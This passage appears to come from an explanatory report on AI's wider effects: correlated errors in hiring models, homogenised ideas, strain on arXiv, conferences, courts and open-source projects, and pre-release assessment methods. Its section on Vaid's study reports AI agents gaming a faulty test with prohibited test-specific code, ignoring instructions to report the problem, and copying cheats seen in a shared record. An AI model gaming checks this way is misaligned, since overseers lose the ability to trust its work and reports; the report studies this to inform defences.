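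Competition did little for the people whom every service failed. When one service improved, 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed were on items that both rivals also got wrong, but those items accounted for only about 10 percent of its actual improvements. In one year, Amazon's text service fixed 78 such failures on one dataset and created 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists, using 656 images of skin lesions. The two models tended to fail on the same images, and the two dermatologists did so more often. Replacing people with software doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of judgement, since doctors have similar textbooks and training. But the models' joint failures on the darkest skin were 8.2 percentage points more common than independent errors would predict, while those on the lightest skin were 1.5 points less common. The dermatologists'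 joint failures showed no significant difference by skin tone. The study covered only two models and two doctors, so the result may not hold for others.

### One vendor's job applicants

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that recommends for or against job applicants based on their results in online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained its records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software did not recommend 42 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected those.

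Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent were recommended for none. If every job had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent were recommended for none, compared with less than 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation. For every number of applications, the observed share also exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which uses each job's actual rejection rate.

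The likely reason is that these applicants were not assessed afresh each time. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 related jobs to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

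For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently, which they take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from centralised screening. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some of them would collect more rejections than chance predicts even from 108 careful human recruiters.

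### When the screeners are language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, so an employer choosing among hundreds of them has less variety than it might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a good model's remaining mistakes are mostly plausible ones.

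Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who used language models to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those who got no interview may have been unsuited to the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied when this agreement arises during development. They tested two versions of ten models from different companies: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished version, which has had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred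 the other one. If each model's preferences had been random, about 1 percent of candidates would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6 percent, and the finished ones excluded 17.3 percent.

Most of the increase arose because the finished models paid more attention to qualifications, as employers want, and so agreed more about which candidates were better. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older candidates. The finished models excluded 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Human employers discriminate too, but unevenly, so someone whom one firm rejects because of age may do better at the next. The test used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full CVs, so the percentages are not forecasts for real applicants.

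### Does anyone lose a job?

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan knows the problem well, having co-written the 2021 proof. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether the employers share one ranking or use ninety different ones. When a firm's first choice takes a job elsewhere, the firm moves down its list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. They also think an extra interview is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job.

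Kim and colleagues' simulations give this argument some support. When firms kept making offers until they had filled their jobs, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better if all firms shared a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

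The argument applies only when the number of places is fixed. When all three voice assistants misunderstand someone's accent, nobody else gains a working one as a result, so the argument does not justify the failures that Toups and colleagues found. Hedden and Raghavan accept that goods without a fixed number of places are different.

Even where the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will respond when people gain experience or qualifications. This is reasonable for skills, but less convincing when a vendor reuses old game results for most of a year. It also doesn't help a candidate who gets lower scores from the models for being 50.

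### Similar ideas and similar phrases

People also ask chatbots for ideas, and relying on the same few models might narrow what they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions that have many good answers, about 15 percent of which asked for help with brainstorming. They put 100 of the questions to 25 language models, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. For 79 percent of model-question pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Possible causes include shared training data and training on other models' output.

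In the best-known example, all 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and on a chart the 1,250 answers appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined those answers with several methods, all of which contradicted the two-group description. They also objected to the comparison with answers to unrelated questions, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles advice about a job interview, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues do state that random pairs of answers show only the scale of the scores and are not a matched baseline.

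Some excess similarity remained after accounting for this criticism, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, so the narrowness is at least partly a default that users can change, though most probably won't try.

A better baseline is what people write in response to the same request. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. That makes the effect more credible, but it concerns the models' output, not the finished work of people who use them. These may differ, since a novelist could ask a model for ten plots to learn which ones to avoid. To measure a loss of variety in culture, researchers would need to compare whole collections of what people publish with and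 without AI help, because each story could be good by itself.

### Cheating in a network of agents

Job-screening models can make the same mistake without any contact between them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often also read one another's work, so one agent's behaviour can change another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that contained a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions prohibited code that recognised particular test inputs and required agents to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote the prohibited code to pass the test.

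In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and could see the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The others all ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the network was also a monoculture. The record the agents saw did not show whether anyone's code had been accepted.

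The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This gap may overstate how much agents influence one another, because agents working on a problem that invites cheating are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who do. Agents also cheated more after watching honest teammates fail, even when nobody had shown them how to cheat.

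Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence that agents influence one another, because they changed only what an agent saw. In one, 44 percent of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheat, and 96 percent did when they saw a single one. In another, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when Vaid added a note that an audit had later overturned the decision and penalised the cheater. An AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejected code still shows other agents a method that passes the test, so cheating can spread even when a company blocks bad work, if it leaves that work in a shared folder.

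Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 percent instead of 30 percent after three rounds. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82 percent cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

It is less clear how long the habit of cheating lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other agents. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks no agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

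The results depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed models might therefore resist the spread of cheating, but Vaid did not test one, and the 64 honest agents already in each network did not stop it. The more immediate lesson for assessors is that testing an agent alone can be badly misleading, since only 7 percent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone.

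### Correcting a shared fault

One advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can reach every user. If the three employers in the earlier example share a model that wrongly rejects 20 percent of applicants, fixing it helps all of those applicants at all three firms. If the employers use three separate products, each has to find and fix its own errors, and Toups and colleagues' results suggest that those fixes will mostly help people whom the other products already serve well. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect in one ranking than in the combined effect of many.

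Finding shared failures requires comparing results across employers, because each employer sees only its own rejections and cannot tell whether every other employer rejected the same applicants. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators use standard tests to measure how closely different firms' biases match. Sharing a model also means that a bad update reaches every firm using it as quickly as a good one would.

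A shared model can also combine many opinions. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, firms that each made an independent assessment hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate assessment. Firms that pooled all the independent assessments into a shared average did best. But somebody has to keep producing those assessments, and a firm that can buy the average has little reason to pay for its own.

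A shared system can also stop gathering evidence about people it has misjudged. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They prove that, given enough time, separate groups identify the better of two options more reliably than one group that shares everything and always picks the current favourite. Large platforms already reduce the problem by sometimes showing results they rate lower. An employer could do the same by interviewing a few people whom the shared model ranks near the bottom, though some of those interviews would lead nowhere.

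## What do AI systems do to courts, science and other institutions?

Courts, journals and software projects all depend on people who check documents that others send them. A small number of judges and referees could keep up when documents took a lot of work to produce. A lawyer needed days to research a brief, and a mathematician needed months to prove a theorem. AI has greatly reduced that work, but judging the quality of the results still takes people a lot of time.

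Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes how AI has affected moderation at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The site's volunteer moderators used to step in only when somebody submitted papers much faster than people could normally produce them, but with AI, nobody knows what a normal rate is.

Someone who uses AI to prepare a document saves time, but somebody else has to do the extra checking, which makes that checking an externality. It also affects other submitters, who wait longer or have their documents read more hurriedly.

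### Twice the papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list that STOC posted for its 2027 conference has 1,665. If 800 papers got three reviews each, reviewers wrote 2,400 reviews. The same effort now gives each paper:

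2,400 ÷ 1,665 ≈ 1.4 reviews

The real figure may be higher. The list dates from early November, and some papers may have been withdrawn since, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* count a paper as withdrawn if its authors did not upload a video by 16 November. The programme committee could also find more outside reviewers. But to keep three reviews per paper for the whole list, the committee's 99 members would each have to write or arrange about 50 reviews, up from 24.

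With fewer reviews per paper, a committee makes more mistakes even if every reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose each reviewer judges a paper correctly 80 percent of the time and the committee follows the majority. The committee is then right about 90 percent of the time with three independent reviews and 80 percent with one. If 200 of 800 papers deserve a place, a committee with three reviews per paper accepts 179 good papers and 62 weak ones. If it receives another 865 weak papers and has only one review for each paper, it accepts 160 good papers and 293 weak ones, and the weak share of the programme rises from a quarter to almost two-thirds. Even with three reviews per paper, that share would be 46 percent, because the same error rate applies to many more weak papers.

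The damage would be smaller with a real committee, which has a limited number of places and discusses doubtful cases. The assumption that every extra paper is weak is also too harsh. STOC's organisers expect more mediocre papers, but they also worry about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it. Such a proof may deserve a place at the conference, but an audience learns little from a speaker who cannot answer basic questions about it.

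Submissions also rose by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. STOC's organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions was a reasonable guess for 2027, with perhaps many more if they didn't adopt new rules. They adopted the rules and still received more than 1,600, though nobody knows how many they would have received otherwise.

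### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv was growing long before anyone wrote papers with AI. Boboris gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. At the 2016–2024 growth rate, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700. The other 15,600 or so are a rough estimate of what AI added, although some may have other causes and AI was already helping with papers in 2024. The September submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

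Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

One month is not enough to judge the limit. Submissions rose by about 4 percent in October, compared with an average of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. STOC may have contributed to the rise, because its call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference deadline of 2 November. October's total exceeded September's by 1,789, and STOC's list has 1,665 papers. The requirement cannot explain the whole rise, since many of those authors would have posted their papers anyway, some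 of them months earlier. But a measure that one institution takes in response to AI can easily add to the workload of another.

How much a cap on submissions can achieve depends on who is sending the extra papers. If 95 authors submit one paper a month and five submit ten each, the total is 145. A monthly cap of two papers per author reduces that to 105 and affects only those five. If all 100 authors instead go from one paper to two, the total doubles and the same cap doesn't block any of the increase.

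arXiv believes it has a problem of the first kind. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. The October record suggests that much of the growth comes from ordinary authors, or that prolific ones have found somebody else to press the button. The limit applies to the person who submits and not to co-authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns.

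### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier cases to ask a judge to follow them, and chatbots sometimes make such cases up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal AI tools. It grew by about five entries a day between those dates, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025.

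Better reporting probably explains part of the increase. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) invites readers to send in missing cases, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. The count also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases. All of these numbers are tiny compared with the millions of cases that courts handle each year.

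Court filings that cite cases invented by AI take up a lot of time, because an invented case is much harder to expose than to produce. The opposing lawyer has to look for it, fail to find it, rule out a misprint and then tell the judge. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended one case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Judges told Bloomberg Government that the problem distracts them from the merits of their cases.

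Penalties for lawyers' AI errors vary. A federal judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

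Fines make sense for lawyers, who have a duty to check their work and can lose their licences. But Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. A tenant fighting an eviction may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and may not have the money to pay a fine.

Many of these people use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, so some of the extra work may come from courts hearing people who would once have stayed away. Hearing them is part of what courts are for. It is much less clear whether AI has raised the total number of lawsuits, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* acknowledges. Debt and eviction cases also increase when household finances get worse, and a complaint drafted well by a chatbot looks like any other.

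### Reports of bugs that do not exist

Small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Some projects pay rewards for reports of security flaws. A chatbot can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and maintainers cannot safely ignore it, because a real flaw could expose millions of users.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI "slop", and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours on each report. If three people spend an hour on every report, the team spends 60 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability it finds. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed the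 reward for both guessing and careful research.

AI has helped curl as well. In September 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the project a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI analysis tools, and its developers made about 50 fixes as a result. The list was useful because somebody who understood the code had chosen the tools and looked through their output first.

### Who pays for each remedy

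Caps on submissions are simple to run, but they do not distinguish good work from bad. Avasthi (2026), who criticises arXiv's limit, points out that it would hold back a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. A business that sells worthless papers can avoid the limit by rotating the names of its submitters. Avasthi would prefer measures aimed at the few authors causing the problem, particularly since submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while those in other categories doubled.

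SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, adopted a blunter rule. For roughly three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, partly to ease the pressure on moderators, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. It made case-by-case exceptions for empirical research on AI in society. The policy saved reading time but also excluded researchers who had done honest work on the banned topics.

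Fees charge people for the work their submissions create for others. Suppose a project pays $500 for a report of a real flaw, and a machine-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1 percent chance of being right. The sender gains $4 per report on average, and so has reason to send a thousand. A $20 deposit, returned only if the flaw is real, turns that gain into an average loss of almost $16. A careful researcher who is right half the time loses $10 per report on average from the deposit but still expects $250 in rewards. However, the deposit would shut out someone who doesn't have $20 to risk. Similarly, a court fee large enough to deter frivolous lawsuits would also deter poor people with good ones. Courts often waive fees for people who cannot pay, but waivers let some of the bad filings back in.

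Identity checks mainly burden newcomers. Since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough. A student in a well-known department can easily find an endorser there, but someone working outside a university may not know anyone to ask. Identity checks also make penalties possible. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, which would have little effect if those people could return under another name.

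STOC has ended anonymous submission for a similar reason. Its organisers want authors to take responsibility for their work. Knowing who wrote each paper also helps them find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But reviewers may be more lenient with well-known authors.

STOC's video requirement is cleverer because it creates the most work for people who do not understand their own papers. An author has to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. Someone who has spent a year on a proof can do this in an afternoon, but someone who generated five papers over a weekend has to learn all five. It need not take reviewers much time. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member, and the rules do not require anyone to watch. However, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which is hard on nervous speakers and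 people who are less fluent in English. Authors can ask for an exception.

Courts can formally require something similar. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one US state's rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Honest lawyers already do this, so the rule adds little to their work. It makes careless lawyers easier to punish, but the judge or the other side still has to find the bad citations.

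### AI on the reviewers' side

Avasthi argues that arXiv should have built better tools instead of limiting authors. Software could check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and could send papers with their data and code attached through more quickly. (Avasthi dictated the complaints to Claude, which organised them into a draft, and says so at the top.)

Legal citations are a good place to start checking AI's work, because confirming that a case exists only requires looking it up. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare AI's work with real court records. Most of the saving would come from lawyers and litigants using such tools before they file. But a brief can cite real cases and still misdescribe them or make an argument that damages the client, and only somebody who knows the law can find these problems. UNC Law Library cites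 a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. A court that relied on one of these research tools to check a brief could accept a false claim or accuse an honest lawyer.

In science, the best evidence of a benefit comes from a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, covering about 20,000 reviews. An AI tool read some of the reviews and suggested improvements, for instance where a criticism was too vague for the authors to act on. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative. The tool did not reduce the amount of reviewing to be done, because people still had to read the papers and write the reviews before it could comment.

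STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback on their papers for the 2026 conference from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, so that they could find mistakes before submitting. For 2027, reviewers may also use language models if the authors consent, but they remain responsible for their judgements. That responsibility could become a formality if reviewers are in a hurry. Committees that all used the same model would also risk rejecting the same unusual papers. People would then have less say over what counts as good science, a small instance of what the gradual disempowerment argument predicts.

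### When strain becomes failure

An overworked institution has failed only if it has stopped doing its job, and people may disagree about what that job is. FOCS, another theory conference, is surveying researchers about this until 4 January 2027. The *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio lists selecting the best work, spreading results, informal exchange and introducing young researchers to the field, and asks which of these should remain priorities. A conference swamped with submissions could become bad at selecting papers but still be an excellent place to meet people.

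Delay is the easiest sign to measure, but it gives little warning. Suppose moderators can handle 100 papers a day, and papers arrive at random and vary in how long they take. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is:

1 ÷ (papers handled per day − papers arriving per day)

If moderators can handle 100 submissions a day, the wait is a twentieth of a day when 80 arrive daily, a fifth of a day when 95 arrive, and a full day when 99 arrive. Between 80 and 99, submissions rise by less than a quarter, but the wait becomes 20 times as long. Above 100, the backlog grows every day until authors give up, the moderators get help, or they start to read less carefully. An institution should therefore track how close it is to capacity as well as how long people wait.

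Moderators can eliminate the delay by reading less carefully, but they then make more errors, so neither figure means much without the other. A conference can measure its errors by sending a random sample of papers to two separate committees. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times. Peer review was therefore unreliable well before the current surge in submissions, and anyone who blames AI for bad decisions needs that earlier figure for comparison. STOC could repeat the exercise with 100 of its papers, but it would need a few hundred extra reviews when it is already short of them.

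Public trust matters too, particularly for courts, which depend on losing parties accepting the result. But trust can fall for political reasons unrelated to AI. It can also fall because newspapers report that judges have caught invented citations, even though catching them is a sign that the court is working.

A more direct sign is a judge's decision that cites an invented case. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on cases that did not exist, which the appeals judges suspected AI had made up. One party's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. Court systems could look for more such orders by automatically checking the citations in their own orders every month. The count should be zero, since each confirmed instance would mean that false law had got past the lawyers and the judge and into a binding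 order.

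## Can these effects be assessed before release?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

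The decline of Stack Overflow fits this description. In 2022 OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT in many ways, but hardly anyone foresaw that a busy public forum would be down to 1,442 new questions a month by July 2026. Now the decline is obvious, but withdrawing ChatGPT would not reverse it, because programmers would switch to another chatbot.

The dilemma does not always hold. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* questions three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and power. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often ignore Collingridge's remedies. He wanted societies to keep alternatives available, choose technologies whose faults they can correct, and avoid depending on a few very large units. Experience with similar decisions can also help when little is known about a new technology. For example, an assessor can expect trouble when one supplier's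 pricing model serves most of the landlords in a city, even without understanding the model's code.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model can do well on past data and then do poorly because people respond to its release. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to someone its model considers risky, and the higher rate makes that person more likely to default.

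Suppose that 10 percent of borrowers would default if the bank treated them all as safe, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest rates enough to add half a point to defaults:

default rate = 10 + 0.5 × predicted rate

The bank trains its first model on records from before it adjusted rates for risk, so the model predicts 10 percent. After release, 15 percent default. The bank retrains the model on the new records and it predicts 15 percent, but then 17.5 percent default. In the next two rounds, the default rate is 18.75 percent and then about 19.4 percent. It settles at 20 percent, because a prediction of 20 percent leads to a default rate of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percent, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

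At that point the model's predictions are correct on average, but twice as many people default as when the bank treated everyone as safe. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy would see it improve with every round.

Retraining settles here because each round halves the distance to 20 percent. If each predicted point added 1.2 points to defaults, the rate would go from 22 to 36 to 54 percent and keep rising until the bank stopped lending. A prediction can also reduce the outcome it predicts. If a traffic app predicts a ten-minute delay, drivers may avoid the road, so there is no delay. An app retrained on that day's data predicts a clear road, the drivers come back, and the delay returns. The predictions could alternate forever.

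Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which scores the model's errors, and β limits how abruptly that function's slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining is guaranteed to settle only if a one-unit change in the prediction moves the average outcome by less than one unit. The bank's figure is 0.5. If ε is too large, or the loss function lacks either property, retraining may never settle.

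The bank has no data before release on how borrowers will respond, but after two rounds it can estimate the response, at least in this simple case. The prediction rose by 5 points and defaults rose by 2.5, which gives the 0.5 in the formula and so the eventual 20 percent. Monitoring the first rounds can therefore help predict the eventual outcome long before it occurs.

This works only if people keep responding in the same way. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows the response to depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. For example, some groups may get the information and money they need to adapt before others do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model treats books at home as a sign that a child will succeed. Richer families could do this first, so the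 model's errors might fall mostly on poorer ones for years before the average settled.

### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, people describe a planned system and its setting, usually by answering a questionnaire, and receive a rating of its likely effects. In a method from *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024), each question concerns at least three ethical principles, and evaluators use the results to assign each principle one of three impact levels. Impact assessments are cheap and make a company think about who might be affected. But a questionnaire cannot supply knowledge that the people answering it lack, such as how borrowers will respond to a new interest rate.

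Environmental impact assessments have a longer record, though few people have checked it. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. Auditors could check 488 of them and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 percent of those they could check and 44 percent of the total. According to *Canadian Consulting Engineer*, a 1991 review of 181 Australian impact statements found the predictions less than 50 percent accurate.

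Predictions of benefits need checking too, because they can persuade officials to accept harm. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia. The benefits came later and were smaller than predicted. The researchers note that such comparisons are rare.

AI is probably harder to assess in this way than a mine, which stays in one place and does one thing. There is also even less of a record to learn from. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts 234 documented public-sector AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, almost none of them evaluated. It also describes light assessments of 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which cost little and found problems that were still easy to fix. These results are a good reason to do more light assessments, but they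 do not show how well assessors predict effects on people outside the system.

### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Safety engineers use two main methods to look for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system's parts or steps and ask how each could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the losses they want to prevent. They then map who controls what and which information each controller gets, and look for actions that could cause a loss even if nothing breaks.

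STPA suits downstream effects better. An analysis of rent-setting software might start with the loss "tenants pay more than they would under competition". The property manager controls the rent and sees the building's occupancy and the software's recommendation. The supplier sees how often its customers accept recommendations. Neither has to monitor rents in buildings without the software, so the harm to tenants there can grow without either noticing. The analysis would lead to requirements such as limiting automatic acceptance of recommendations or assigning someone to track the city's rents.

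*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of an image generator. Neither study shows that the hazards identified are the ones that will occur. STPA does not estimate how likely a risk is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains, so nobody can score its accuracy the way the British auditors scored environmental predictions. Some years after release, reviewers could at least check how many of the harms that occurred had been identified beforehand.

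### Simulations with artificial agents

A simulation needs a model of the setting and a set of agents with rules for how they behave. An assessor can run it under different conditions, such as 5, 50 or 90 percent adoption, to see possible outcomes before anyone has bought the product.

The weak point of a simulation is usually how it models the agents' behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated loan applicants, using real credit data for the applicants' initial circumstances. But they chose the formula for how much applicants would change their finances to get a loan. Such a simulation can show whether a model would stabilise under repeated retraining if people responded in the assumed way, but not whether they do respond that way.

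Evidence from real markets gives some support to Calvano and colleagues' simulation of pricing algorithms, since margins rose at German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. However, the stations adopted the software before the simulation was published, so the simulation did not forecast the rise.

Some researchers now use language models as the agents. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a separate agent. The agents predicted the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. However, answering a survey is much easier to imitate than spending three months looking for a flat in a rising market. Language models also tend to resemble one another more than people do, so a simulated crowd may lack the unusual responses that start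 a trend.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can combine statistics with experience of similar technologies, and their forecasts are easy to score later if they include a number and a date. Experts do fairly well at forecasting quantities that somebody already counts. STOC's organisers made a prediction close to the number of papers they received for 2027, and IDC changed its forecast for phone shipments in 2026 by less than three percentage points between August and December.

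Experts have made larger errors about AI, both underestimating and overestimating its progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave an average probability of about 9 percent that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave about 2 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but five years later hospitals still needed more radiologists.

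A forecast of a downstream effect usually depends on several uncertain steps. To estimate the share of jobs a system will eliminate, an expert might multiply together the share of work it can do, the share of firms that will adopt it, and the fraction of the saved labour those firms will cut. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. An assessor learns more from the separate estimates than from the combined figure, because they can check each one as data come in.

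### Staged release

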